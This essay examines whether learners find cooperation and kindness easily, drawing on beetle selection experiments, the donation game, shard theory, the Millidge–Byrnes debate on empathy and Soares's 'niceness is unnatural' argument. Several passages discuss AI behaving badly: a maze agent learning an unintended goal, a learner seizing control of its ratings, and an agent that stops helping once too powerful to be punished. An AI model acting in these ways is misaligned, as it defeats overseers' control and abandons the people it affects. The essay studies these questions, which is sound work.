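# Do Learning Systems Find Cooperation and Kindness Easily? Learning, Training Partners and Evolved Biases

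## What it means for a learner to find kindness easily

Children learn to share, take turns and help other people with fairly little instruction. It is an open question whether other learners would learn to do the same. A learner here is anything that changes its behaviour with experience, such as a child, a rat or a computer program. One possible answer is that any capable learner can easily find cooperation and care for others. The opposite answer is that humans find them easily because evolution gave them biases toward both, and that a learner without those biases would behave differently. Other positions lie in between. A few inborn social drives may explain most of this behaviour, or self-interest may be enough to produce it as long as partners adapt to each other.

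A 1976 experiment on flour beetles shows why a human observer's sense of what is easy can mislead. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, the biologist Michael Wade sorted groups of *Tribolium castaneum* by their number of adults every 37 days and bred the next groups from the ones he picked. He picked large groups in one treatment and small groups in another. A control series, in which he did not choose among groups, showed what selection among individuals would do by itself.

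The experiment bore on a dispute in biology. V. C. Wynne-Edwards had argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group, since groups that did so would outlast groups that ate all their food. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which such selection among groups works best: the groups are small, their members are closely related, few migrants pass between them, and a group that fails dies out completely. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for the process to explain much cooperation. In a laboratory, an experimenter can select among groups, which seldom happens in nature.

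People who hear about the small-group treatment tend to guess that the beetles will restrain their breeding. On the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributed that guess to a value-laden prior, a tendency to think first of plans and outcomes that already respect human values.

The groups did shrink, and Wade saw a response within three or four generations. According to the summary in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), after nine rounds of selection, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and groups selected for small size averaged 20. The small groups became small in different ways. Some ate more of their eggs and young than the controls did, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Laying fewer eggs is the closest of these to the restraint that people expect, but popular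 retellings often leave it out and present cannibalism as the whole result.

Cannibalism was easy for selection to find because the beetles already practised it. Flinn and Campbell (2012), in *Effects of Flour Conditioning on Cannibalism of T. castaneum Eggs and Pupae*, describe it as a major influence on the numbers of this species. The highest rate of egg-eating they recorded was 12 eggs over four days, by larvae. Cannibalism also benefits the individual, because a beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and leaves its own offspring with fewer rivals, whereas a beetle that lays fewer eggs just has fewer offspring. In Wade's controls, numbers fell from over 200 adults to near 50 although nobody was choosing among the groups, so selection among individuals was already reducing population size.

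Restraint can still evolve. Goldsby and colleagues tested this with self-replicating computer programs in 400 groups. Each program reproduced faster if it took one of the better-rewarded tasks, but groups that performed a wider variety of tasks were more likely to be copied. Under both pressures, the groups came to perform an average of about 4.5 of the five possible tasks, compared with fewer than one under the within-group pressure alone. In groups of mixed ancestry, the lineages with the better-rewarded tasks held down their own reproduction, which left room for the others. When 5 percent of offspring moved to a different group, the average fell to about three tasks. The contrast with the beetles makes sense. A group can keep its numbers low in many ways, some of them ugly, but it loses its variety of tasks if one lineage crowds out the rest, so selecting for variety also favored restraint.

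### The parts of a learner

A few terms help state the question more exactly. A policy is a rule for what a learner does in each situation, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey". A reward function provides the signal that a learner uses to judge how well it is doing, as a cook uses the taste of a dish. In an animal, it consists of the inborn sources of pleasure and pain. An innate drive is a part of the reward function that the genes fix, so the animal does not have to learn it. A learning algorithm is the procedure that uses experience to change the policy. A cook follows a simple one by altering one ingredient at a time and keeping the change if the dish tastes better.

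Inductive bias is anything in a learner, before it sees data, that makes it settle on some solutions rather than others. For example, a cook who experiments only with what is in the cupboard will never find a recipe that uses saffron if the cupboard has none, however good the dish would be. A prior is an inductive bias that can be written down as how likely each possibility seems before the evidence comes in. Someone whose hall light fails will try a new bulb before suspecting the power station, because a dead bulb seems more likely.

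*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) shows where bias can enter a simulated learner by dividing its learning rule into four parts: a distribution of starting policies, a method for generating alternatives to the current policy, one or more objectives, and a rule for which objective applies at a given moment. The baseline is a selfish learner, which at intervals compares its policy with a slightly altered version and switches only if the change would raise its own payoff, whatever the effect on others. Two selfish learners have the same kind of objective but can still end up with different policies because they started in different places or happened to try different changes, so knowing what a learner is rewarded for is not enough to predict what it will do.

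This vocabulary covers both learning within a lifetime and selection over generations. Learning changes one individual's policy, while selection changes which individuals there are, and so the drives, learning algorithm and inductive biases that the next learners start with. A child who stops hitting because the others refuse to play with her has learned. If infants who find the crying of others unpleasant leave more descendants over many generations, the population has evolved, and its children may then learn to comfort each other with very little practice. McAvoy and colleagues model both processes together. Each player uses a fixed learning rule to revise its policy over the short timescale, and players switch learning rules over the longer one according to how well those rules have worked for them.

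The rate at which the beetles ate eggs changed from one generation to the next, not through learning within a lifetime. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about selection, and it bears on lifetime learning only by analogy. The distinction between selection and learning also complicates the human case, because quick learning in childhood might be the visible last stage of a process whose slow part took place before the child was born.

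### Cooperation, kindness and the donation game

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits others or the group, whatever its motive. Kindness is helping others because one cares about their welfare, even when the helper gains nothing. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder because he will want to borrow her mower in spring is cooperating. If he also clears the snow from her steps on the day she moves away for good, he is probably kind. A learner can learn to cooperate without any tendency towards kindness, and much of the evidence on learning machines and evolving populations concerns only cooperation.

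The donation game gives an exact example of the difference. Each of two players chooses whether to pay a cost c to give the other, the co-player, a larger benefit b. Paying is cooperation and refusing is defection. The payoffs below use b = 2 and c = 1, as McAvoy and colleagues do in several of their simulations, and list the player's own payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
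|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two meet once. If the co-player cooperates, the player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by c in both cases, so two players who each look after their own payoff will both defect and get 0, although both could have had 1. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

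Repetition changes the sums. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and let the co-player use tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did in the round before. Against this policy a player who always cooperates earns b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better when

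(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

Here c/b is 1/2. If the probability of another round, δ, is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and constant cooperation earns 10 while constant defection earns 2. If δ is 0.25, cooperation earns about 1.33 and defection still earns 2. The same threshold applies to more complicated strategies. At δ = 0.9, a player who defects once and then always cooperates gains 2 in the first round, suffers retaliation in the second, and has an expected total of 9.2, still less than 10.

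The players in this calculation don't care about each other. A player cooperates because there may be future rounds, and will defect if those become unlikely enough. To model kindness, we have to change what the player values. Suppose she counts each unit of the co-player's payoff as worth w units of her own. Cooperating in a single round then changes her total by −c + wb, which is positive when w > c/b. With the numbers used here, she will cooperate with a stranger she will never meet again if she gives the stranger's welfare more than half the weight of her own. Valuing the welfare of others for its own sake in this way is called a prosocial preference.

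Self-interest with a long enough future and concern for others thus meet the same threshold, c/b, and they can produce identical behaviour in a long repeated game. To tell them apart, an observer has to remove the prospect of further rounds and see whether the player still helps. Even then some doubt remains, because a player who has spent years in long games may keep cooperating out of habit in a short one.

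### Many equilibria

Tit-for-tat makes cooperation worthwhile, but that does not show that anybody will learn it. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Two tit-for-tat players are at an equilibrium when δ exceeds 1/2. Two players who always defect are also at an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, because a player who cooperates loses 1 each time and gains nothing in return. If one of them switches to tit-for-tat alone, that player loses 1 in the first round, and then both go on defecting.

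McAvoy and colleagues study policies that depend only on the previous round. In the donation game, these policies allow four types of symmetric equilibrium: both players cooperate, both defect, they take turns cooperating, or they use equalizers, which hold the co-player's payoff at a set level whatever the co-player does. After decades of research, researchers understand well which policies can sustain cooperation, but McAvoy and colleagues point out that much less is known about how players learn them, particularly when both are learning at once. In their simulations, pairs of selfish learners mostly ended up in mutual defection.

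### Four meanings of "easy"

A learner might be said to find cooperation or kindness easily if it gets there from many starting points. The starting points from which learning ends at a given solution form that solution's basin of attraction, whose size can vary greatly with δ. Suppose a player considers only two policies, tit-for-tat and always defecting, and let x be the probability she assigns to her co-player using tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 10x − (1 − x) on average and defection earns 2x, so tit-for-tat is better when x is above 1/9. If both players start with x above 1/9, both cooperate, and seeing each other cooperate confirms their trust. At δ = 0.6 they would need x above 2/3, and at δ = 0.5 no starting belief makes tit-for-tat the better choice.

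At δ = 0.9 this makes cooperation look very easy, since eight-ninths of the possible beliefs lead to it. The result depends heavily on which policies the learners can choose from. The simulated learners of McAvoy and colleagues play many rounds with the same b and c, but they start from random policies, choose from a far wider range and move by small changes. Most of their selfish pairs fail to reach cooperation. The size of a basin depends on both the game and the learner, so a figure from one model does not apply to a learner with different starting points.

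"Easy" can also mean that learning takes few trials. Suppose two players always defect, except that each independently tries tit-for-tat in one game out of a hundred. Whoever tries it alone loses 1 and drops it. They can discover its benefit only when both try it in the same game, which happens about once in 10,000 games. Although cooperation is available to them all along, they would probably never discover it in a lifetime of a few hundred games. People who remark on how readily children learn to help usually mean that they learn quickly. This is also the sense of "easy" in which an evolved bias could make the largest difference, by leading both players to try the right strategy early.

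A third possibility is that the solution is simple to specify, so a learner that tries simple policies first will find it soon. Tit-for-tat is simple, but so is always defecting, so simplicity gives cooperation no advantage here. A policy that depends only on the previous round takes five numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. For tit-for-tat, all five are ones and zeros, and for always defecting, all five are zeros.

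Kindness is easy to specify in a game, where "give weight to the other player's payoff" is a short instruction because the payoff is a number in the payoff table. Outside the game, a learner has to work out who has welfare and what improves it, so the instruction stays short only for a learner that already has those concepts.

Finally, a solution may be easy in the sense that it lasts once a learner has reached it. Tit-for-tat does rather poorly by this measure when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns cooperating and defecting. Each now averages 0.5 per round instead of 1, until another accident happens to restore cooperation.

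Cooperation can break down even when nobody makes mistakes. One of the two players can drift from tit-for-tat to cooperating unconditionally, while both still cooperate and earn 1. But the other player could now defect in every round and earn 2, and a selfish learner that happens to try this will keep doing it. Each player's willingness to retaliate had kept defection from paying off, even though neither had needed to retaliate. A player who always helps can be exploited in the same way, losing 1 in every round against a constant defector. Where payoffs decide who leaves descendants, such players will become rarer unless they mostly meet one another or can keep defectors away.

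## The view that kindness comes out of ordinary learning

Selection tends to eliminate players who help everyone, yet people help friends and strangers every day. One explanation is that an ordinary learner may pick up kindness without any special adaptation if it has simple rewards, a good model of the world and other people to learn from.

Several AI researchers have defended versions of this view, partly because they hope that artificial learners could acquire good values in the same way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which explains how simple rewards could lead to values. Beren Millidge argues more narrowly that empathy is a by-product of how mammals learn to predict rewards. Steven Byrnes shares much of their view of the brain but thinks that the empathy Millidge describes would disappear almost at once.

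### How a friend's smile could become a value

Shard theory combines two kinds of learning. In self-supervised learning, a learner predicts what its senses will pick up next and corrects itself when the prediction fails. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing or thinking just before. Pope argued on AXRP that the brain relies on both, with prediction giving a person most of her knowledge and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directing what she does with it. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview, describes the aim of the research as explaining how a learner's rewards relate to the values it ends up with.

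A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that only certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Suppose a girl sees a boy from her class at the bus stop. She thinks of a joke and tells it to him, and he smiles. Her reward circuits respond to the smile. Credit assignment, the process that links a reward to its likely causes, then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the ideas of walking over to him and telling a joke. The next time she sees him, those thoughts come a little more readily. After many such meetings she has what CHAI calls a "friendship-shard". When he is nearby, she thinks of things to do with him, and they appeal to her.

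Whatever usually comes before a reward can also become rewarding. Dog trainers often make a sound before handing over a treat, and in time the dog finds the sound itself rewarding. The girl may likewise come to enjoy hearing the boy's voice on the phone, because smiles have often followed it.

Pope compares reward to a chisel because it shapes people's values, but people do not end up pursuing the reward signal itself. The girl wants to see her friend, and she would turn down an operation that kept her reward circuits active while he moved to another town.

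It is less clear what she has learned to want. It could be the smile, the boy's company or his happiness, and although only the last would be kindness, all three would have earned her the same rewards so far. An experiment that Pope discussed on AXRP shows the same ambiguity in a much simpler learner. Researchers trained a program to find a piece of cheese in mazes whose walls changed, but they always put the cheese in the upper right. When they later moved it, the program went to the upper right anyway. Turner's group looked inside the program and found two influences on its behaviour. It headed for the cheese if there was some nearby, and for the upper right if there was none. The result supports shard theory, because one simple reward had produced two motives that were active in different situations. It also shows that training can produce a motive the trainers did not want.

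Human motives depend on context too. Someone on a diet may hide the Oreos because she knows she will want one when she sees them. Pope points out that a person who attached fixed values to biscuits and fitness would have no reason to do this, since she could weigh one against the other. If kindness consists of shards, we should expect it to vary with context in the same way. A person might feel it strongly when a friend is crying beside her, but only weakly when she reads about a stranger's trouble in a newspaper.

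### The plans that come to mind

Pope distinguishes two ways people have values. The first is the value-laden prior, the tendency that leads people to guess hopefully about Wade's beetles. When asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her down a ladder. An explosion that threw her body into the street would also get her out, but hardly anybody thinks of that unless they are looking for ways the request could go wrong.

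The second is a preference among plans that have already come to mind. Once a person has thought of both the ladder and the stairs, she can judge which is safer. The prior supplies a short list of mostly decent plans, and she uses the preference to choose one or improve it slightly.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that many things affect which plans people think of, including what they did yesterday and what takes least effort. Pope answered that we reserve the word "values" for tendencies that we want to keep, or that people around us want us to keep. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would not much mind a pill that reversed this, but she would mind one that stopped her from being a good person.

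A prior of this kind would make kindness quick as well as common. A child who wants the swing and thinks first of asking for a turn does not have to weigh pushing another child aside. Her prior could have come from her parents' example, stories, past rewards or her genes, so we cannot tell how she got it just from knowing that she has it.

### What the genes supply

Pope's starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment matter about equally, and he told AXRP that he was not arguing for a "blank slatist interpretation" of human learning. He thinks genes work mainly by setting up the learner. They fix some reflexes, make some tastes pleasant, probably make infants look more at faces, and determine which parts of the brain lie close together. They do not contain the idea of ice cream, but a child with a strong inborn taste for sugar learns to want ice cream if it is available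 where she lives. Turner thinks genes can do little more than this because they cannot specify in advance where in the brain a learned concept will form.

Pope also described an experiment that complicates this picture. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. They then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although learning from past reward alone would have kept them away, since their experience of it had only been unpleasant. Pope followed Byrnes in attributing this to an inborn circuit. The rat learns which things predict salt, and when its body lacks salt, the circuit makes those things attractive.

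The example of the girl at the bus stop assumes that a smile is rewarding. On AXRP, Filan suggested a hardwired response to smiling faces as one of the brain's simple rewards, and Pope broadly accepted his description. If smiles are rewarding from birth, an innate social drive started the process and ordinary learning only built on it. If smiles instead became rewarding because food, warmth and games tended to follow them, evolution contributed less, but the girl's interest in the boy may depend on what she gets from him. Shard theory is compatible with either account, because it explains how a value grows from rewards but not how social those rewards were at the start.

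### How readily good values form

Pope has another argument that kindness does not depend on finely tuned genes. He believes a learner's inductive bias comes largely from its data. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a network to classify points as inside or outside a circle of radius 1, then examined how small changes to its internal settings would alter its answers. Most changes made the circle bigger or smaller, and few changed the answer for just one point. Training had therefore affected what the network could easily learn next. Pope also cites a finding that image classifiers of different designs learn to recognise images in much the same order. If brains work similarly, a child who grows up among people could acquire a bias towards human values from experience.

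Pope's evidence from humans comes from people with unusual senses or brains. Blind people take in very different data from sighted people, and some people have had only one hemisphere of the brain since shortly after birth. Evolution probably did little to prepare the learning process for either condition. Yet Pope sees no important difference between these people's values and other people's, and he concludes on AXRP that it is "weirdly easy to learn morality" from quite varied data.

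If he is right about the facts, the comparison shows that human values develop despite large changes in a learner's senses and wiring, but not that they would develop without inborn social rewards. A blind child presumably still enjoys being held and hears whether her mother is pleased. She also grows up among people who praise her for sharing. A better test would use a learner that had ordinary human data but none of the human drives.

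Pope also thinks that the wish to be good is simple. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes. "I want to be a good person" stays the same from one case to the next, even though working out what is good can be very complicated. By the same reasoning, always being honest is simpler than lying whenever the listener will not notice, because the second policy requires a new judgement about each listener.

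Filan replied that always giving the same answer is simpler still. Pope agreed, and said that learners avoid it only because it does not fit the data. Filan then gave another simple rule, "do whatever people will rate highly", which differs from being good when people judge poorly. Pope accepted that training on ratings would produce highly rated behaviour, but he expected the learner to repeat the kinds of thinking that had led to good ratings, not to seize control of the ratings. For a child, the equivalent rule would be to please whoever is watching. This is about as simple as being kind and brings much the same praise, so a preference for simple rules would not explain why a child learned one and not the other.

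Pope claims only that prediction and reward are the kind of process that can produce real values, so it is worth looking for conditions under which they produce good ones. He notes that "some humans are evil", and that a theory of human values that ruled this out must be wrong.

### From "I am hurt" to "she is hurt"

Shard theory needs a reward that has something to do with other people. Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) instead starts with a learner whose rewards are entirely selfish.

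Such a learner has a world model, which keeps track of what is happening around it, and a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation will turn out to be. It needs these estimates because it cannot try everything. A person, for example, can predict that a fire will hurt without putting a hand in it. The world model uses largely the same concept of a burnt hand whoever the hand belongs to, because separate full sets of concepts for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model has learned to rate burnt hands as bad, so it also gives a bad estimate when somebody else burns a hand. Millidge calls the result proto-empathy.

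For example, suppose the reward model has two weights, a for "someone is hurt" and b for "it is me". It estimates the reward as a + b when the learner herself is hurt and as a when a friend is hurt. Both weights start at 0, and each of her own injuries brings a reward of −1. Whenever an estimate is wrong, every weight that contributed to it moves by the same small step in the right direction. As long as she has experienced only her own injuries, a and b change together, so both end up at −1/2. The first time she sees a friend get hurt, her estimate is therefore −1/2, half as bad as for an injury of her own, although she has lost nothing.

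Millidge separates three things that people call empathy. The first is working out what somebody else thinks and feels, which any good world model should learn to do because it helps predict what people will do next. This ability isn't kind in itself, since a torturer can use it too. The second is feeling an echo of somebody's pain, and the third is wanting to help. Millidge traces the last two to the same sort of generalisation in different systems. The echo comes from circuits that predict bodily reactions such as flinching, and the wish to help comes from the reward model.

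If this view is right, empathy should be a matter of degree, it should be stronger towards those who resemble us, and nearly all mammals and birds should have some of it. Millidge reports that people feel more for members of their own group and for species closely related to ours. Rats become more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks, and they will not pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. Dolphins and elephants nurse sick companions, including some unrelated ones.

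These findings fit both Millidge's theory and the one he wants to replace. A mechanism that evolved for helping relatives and allies would also favour similar individuals and be common among social animals. The two theories differ over solitary animals, to which Millidge's argument applies equally. In the comments on Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), one reader asserted, without citing a study, that territorial mammals show no general empathy. Solid evidence of this would count heavily against Millidge's theory.

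If empathy is automatic, cruelty needs explaining. Millidge argues that people learn to suppress their automatic response. He cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents, whose brains responded at first to the suffering of both groups. Moments later, the response to the other side weakened and the response to their own side grew. This timing fits his view, though teenagers have had many years to learn the early response too. Psychopaths are a harder case because they seem to lack the empathy that is supposed to be automatic. Millidge answers that they have wider problems, including blunted emotions and difficulty learning from punishment, as one would expect if their reward models were generally faulty.

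### Tofu and feta

Byrnes raised his main objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as an example. A child who finds eating chocolate rewarding may at first expect a reward when she watches someone else eat it, because the two situations are alike. But she tastes nothing, and the prediction error corrects her reward model until it predicts a reward only when she is the one eating.

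*Against empathy-by-default* develops the point by comparing tofu and feta. Both are pale and can be picked up with a fork, but an adult who loves feta does not like tofu any better for it, because she has tasted both and has a separate opinion of each. Byrnes then compares eating tofu, which lets one taste it and relieves hunger, with watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it, which does neither. A brain that can distinguish tofu from feta should easily distinguish these two experiences, which differ much more.

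In the two-weight model, the girl's estimate is corrected when she sees her friend get hurt. She feels no pain, so the reward is 0 instead of the −1/2 she estimated. This moves a towards 0, and her own later injuries move b towards −1. Suppose each weight moves by a tenth of the error after each event, and she alternates between seeing her friend hurt and being hurt herself. Her reaction to her friend's pain shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.26 after ten events of each kind, and to about −0.05 after fifty. With enough experience it disappears, and she associates all the badness of an injury with "it is me".

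Byrnes expects a real brain to learn this far more quickly. He allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but he expects the effect to last less than five minutes. He also accepts that thinking about someone else's happiness and feeling happy oneself probably involve some of the same neurons throughout life. He thinks this overlap helps people understand each other but gives them no reason to care. Posts from November and December 2025 still link to his argument.

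People do still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, which looks like a lasting spillover. Byrnes thinks the brain doesn't unlearn this reaction because a needless wince does almost no harm. If a movement at the edge of one's vision has a 2 percent chance of being a fist, it is worth tensing up fifty times to be ready once. He also thinks the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide when to cringe, so those judgements can be far more precise. This would explain how someone could flinch at a stranger's injury and still not help.

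One weakness of the food comparison is that a single bite of feta settles the matter, while other people's feelings are hard to observe and often have delayed effects on us. The correction may therefore take longer than five minutes, but it still reaches the same result unless something stops it.

### What could keep the spillover going

In the two-weight model, the weight a settles at the reward that actually follows the sight of a friend in pain. If that reward is 0, the spillover fades, but if it is reliably −0.3, a stays at −0.3. A lasting motive therefore needs a lasting source of reward or punishment. Several possible sources came up in the discussion of the two essays.

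Millidge agreed with Byrnes that the correction is real, and remarked that people do lose sensitivity to things they see often. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another part of the brain detects the initial response and supplies its own reward, which might make a friend's pain unpleasant and an enemy's pain enjoyable. When another commenter proposed that humans have an evolved nudge towards empathy, Millidge said that this was partly what he had meant. In his view, evolution or training can shape the overlap between self and other into social or antisocial feelings. He also agreed that strong optimisation against the overlap would probably remove it.

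This answer resolves most of the disagreement. Byrnes also thinks it plausible that evolved social instincts make use of the overlap. But ordinary learning is then not enough to produce kindness, because the extra mechanism determines whether a rival's pain hurts us or pleases us. A commenter on Millidge's essay noticed a similar problem with the generalisation itself. Seeing Millidge enjoy chocolate might teach a learner that chocolate is good for the learner to eat, and if there is only one bar, the two will quarrel over it.

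Dependence on others could also keep the reward from falling to zero. A small child whose mother is ill gets less attention and perhaps a worse dinner, so her mother's distress does predict something bad for her. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that being nice benefits people in almost every environment, and that they learn to feel good about it for that reason. Byrnes answered that people lose what they learn this way once the reason for it is gone. As a child he did not drive because it was illegal and dangerous, but once he was old enough he started driving without hesitation. He added that teenagers often care little about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it.

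Matthew Barnett suggested how learned niceness could outlast its usefulness. In a society with working laws, he argued, most people learn that theft and violence do not benefit them. They then adopt "do not steal" as a moral rule, which survives changes in circumstances better than a practical rule would. Byrnes objected that it is also generally wise to wear shoes that fit and to use a bookmark, yet nobody feels guilty about losing their place in a book. Barnett replied that people moralise the behaviour that others teach them to see as moral, perhaps because someone who thinks theft is truly wrong is easier to trust. Byrnes held that the readiness to absorb such teaching and take pride in it is itself innate. Barnett's account explains well why moral rules differ between societies, but it is less complete on why people adopt moral rules at all.

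Shard theory also suggests that a child might deliberately protect her kindness, though neither essay discusses this. People try to protect some of their values, as the dieter does when she hides the Oreos. A girl who already cares about her friend might avoid company in which she would learn to laugh at him, and so keep a motive that her rewards alone would have worn away. This could work for an older child who can think about what sort of person she wants to be. But it cannot preserve a spillover that fades in infancy, years before the child could want to keep it, so something else must have made her care by the time she can make that choice.

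## The view that kindness is an accident of human evolution

If ordinary learning alone cannot keep a child's concern for others alive, evolution probably supplied what is missing. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares argues that what evolution supplied was peculiar to our ancestors, rather than something nearly every social creature needs. He thinks a mind with a different history would probably not become kind, even if its training rewarded kind behaviour. Soares is mainly concerned with artificial minds, but much of his argument is about why people are kind.

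Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against building superintelligent AI. A short page of the supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, gives four reasons for their view, which mostly match Soares's claims from 2022. The main addition is a comparison between natural selection and how developers train AI systems.

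### Why sociopaths have not taken over

Soares first describes the view he wants to refute, which holds that other people reward a young mind for playing nicely with them and punish it for crossing them. There may be only a few ways to grow up successfully in these conditions, and a common one may be to make other people's wishes part of one's own goals. Developers who aimed for kindness would then have a good chance of starting an AI at a point from which learning would lead it to kindness. The AI might not share our taste in art or jokes, but it would respect what we want. Soares tentatively attributes parts of this view to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory, which traces values to past rewards.

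As evidence, Soares points out that sociopathy has not spread through the whole human population, as it should have if people without concern for others left more descendants. People are good at noticing cheats and those who want a deal with them but do not care about them, and both do less well. He adds an important condition, that caring is useful "in the current social equilibrium".

The donation game shows why. Suppose that the person helped gains 2 and the helper loses 1. Kind people help each other but refuse to help anyone they recognise as callous, and they recognise a callous partner with probability d. Where almost everyone is kind, a kind person earns 1 per meeting and a callous person earns 2(1 − d), so kindness pays better if d is above 1/2. If only a fraction x of the population is kind, a kind person earns x − (1 − x)(1 − d), because she loses 1 to every callous partner she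 fails to recognise, and a callous person earns 2x(1 − d). Kindness then pays better when x > (1 − d)/d. If people recognise four out of five callous partners, kindness will spread once more than a quarter of the population is kind, but a few kind people in a callous population will do worse than their neighbours.

The failure of sociopathy to take over is therefore good evidence that kindness can last once it is common, but much weaker evidence that it would become common in most populations. The calculation also leaves out people's motives for helping. A person who helped only to protect her reputation would do as well as a kind person, as long as others could rely on her.

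### Other ways to win trust

Soares starts from this gap. In his account, kindness spread because kind people had more children, presumably since others trusted them sooner and allied with them. Adopting some of an ally's goals is one way to earn trust, but a long record of honesty can earn it too. A mind could also let others inspect its thinking to see what it plans to do, or two potential allies could merge so that neither could betray the other.

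Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. A person who sees an oddly coloured patch of ground may dig there just because she wants to know what is underneath. Another mind might have no such urge, but remember that odd patches have sometimes hidden something valuable, and dig whenever digging takes little effort. Either would find anything valuable buried there. Similarly, a good chess player protects her pawns without being fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship and honour are human ways of achieving things that a different mind could achieve by calculation.

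One reader of the 2022 essay objected to its title, arguing that niceness occurs often and reliably in nature, so "contingent" would describe it better than "unnatural". "Contingent" implies that kindness depends on certain conditions but leaves open how common those conditions are. Many animals live near their relatives and meet the same individuals repeatedly, which favours friendly behaviour. Hostile behaviour is also common in nature. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions so that they can have more of their own.

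Describing a substitute for kindness is enough to show that one exists, but how often learners settle on each substitute is an empirical question. If Soares is right, learners that can keep a public record of their conduct should come to rely on it and stop helping when nobody will find out. If kindness is the solution learners find most readily, many should keep helping even then. Humans are a partial counterexample to Soares, since they care about their reputations and still became kind.

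### The details of human kindness

A prosocial preference in the donation game can be specified with one number, the weight w that a player gives to the other player's payoff. Human kindness involves many more details, including how far to adopt somebody else's goals, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to notice, how to guard against fakers, and what separates tolerance from friendship. Soares expects these details to differ in a very different mind, and he doubts that people would recognise the result as niceness.

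His example is the way power corrupts people. A slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind in a different way, and nobody would know to watch for it. Suppose a player gives a weight of 0.8 to anyone who could retaliate against her and 0 to anyone who could not. She behaves like someone who cares about everybody when she is among equals, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 1/2. She stops helping once she is too powerful for others to retaliate.

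Soares thinks we should expect such quirks because selection favoured kindness only for its effect on the number of descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Squirrels with an urge to hoard nuts survived more winters, and selection could produce that urge far more easily than a squirrel that planned its whole life around having offspring.

Our ancestors had only a limited ability to deceive one another or to keep track of who was related to whom. In the supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that feelings for family, lovers and friends therefore blurred into a general goodwill. They imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such an alien might feel more loyalty to someone who shares 50 percent of its ancestry than to someone who shares 12.5 percent, and never feel kinship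 with outsiders.

On this view, human kindness also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that every course of history would have led people to care about everyone. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like us, though that figure is a guess.

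A commenter on Soares's later essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* found a list of about ten such accidents unconvincing, because it assumes from the start that kindness is very strange. The objection is strong, because many different series of accidents could still lead to kindness. To show that kindness is an accident, one would have to show that different accidents would not have produced it, and the history of one species cannot show that.

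Another reader mostly accepted that kindness was an accident of human evolution, but did not think this mattered much to an engineer. Those accidents affect us now only through the brains they produced, the reader argued, so someone who understood how those brains generate kindness could copy the mechanism without rerunning evolution. This reply supports proposals to copy human social drives, but it gives no reason to expect kindness from a learner that no one deliberately built to be kind.

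According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI may well be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. Even a small weight on the welfare of others can matter if the helper gives up little by helping. A player with w = 0.01 helps whenever the benefit to others is more than a hundred times what it gives up, and a very powerful AI might find many ways to help that meet this condition. But slight kindness can offer little protection, since most people eat animals despite being somewhat nice to them.

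If the details matter as much as Soares thinks, learners from slightly different social environments should disagree about whom to help in a situation none of them has seen before. If kindness is a broad and stable solution, they should mostly agree. These predictions are easier to test than any estimate about aliens, because a researcher can vary the training environment and keep the new situation the same.

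### Empathy and the human brain

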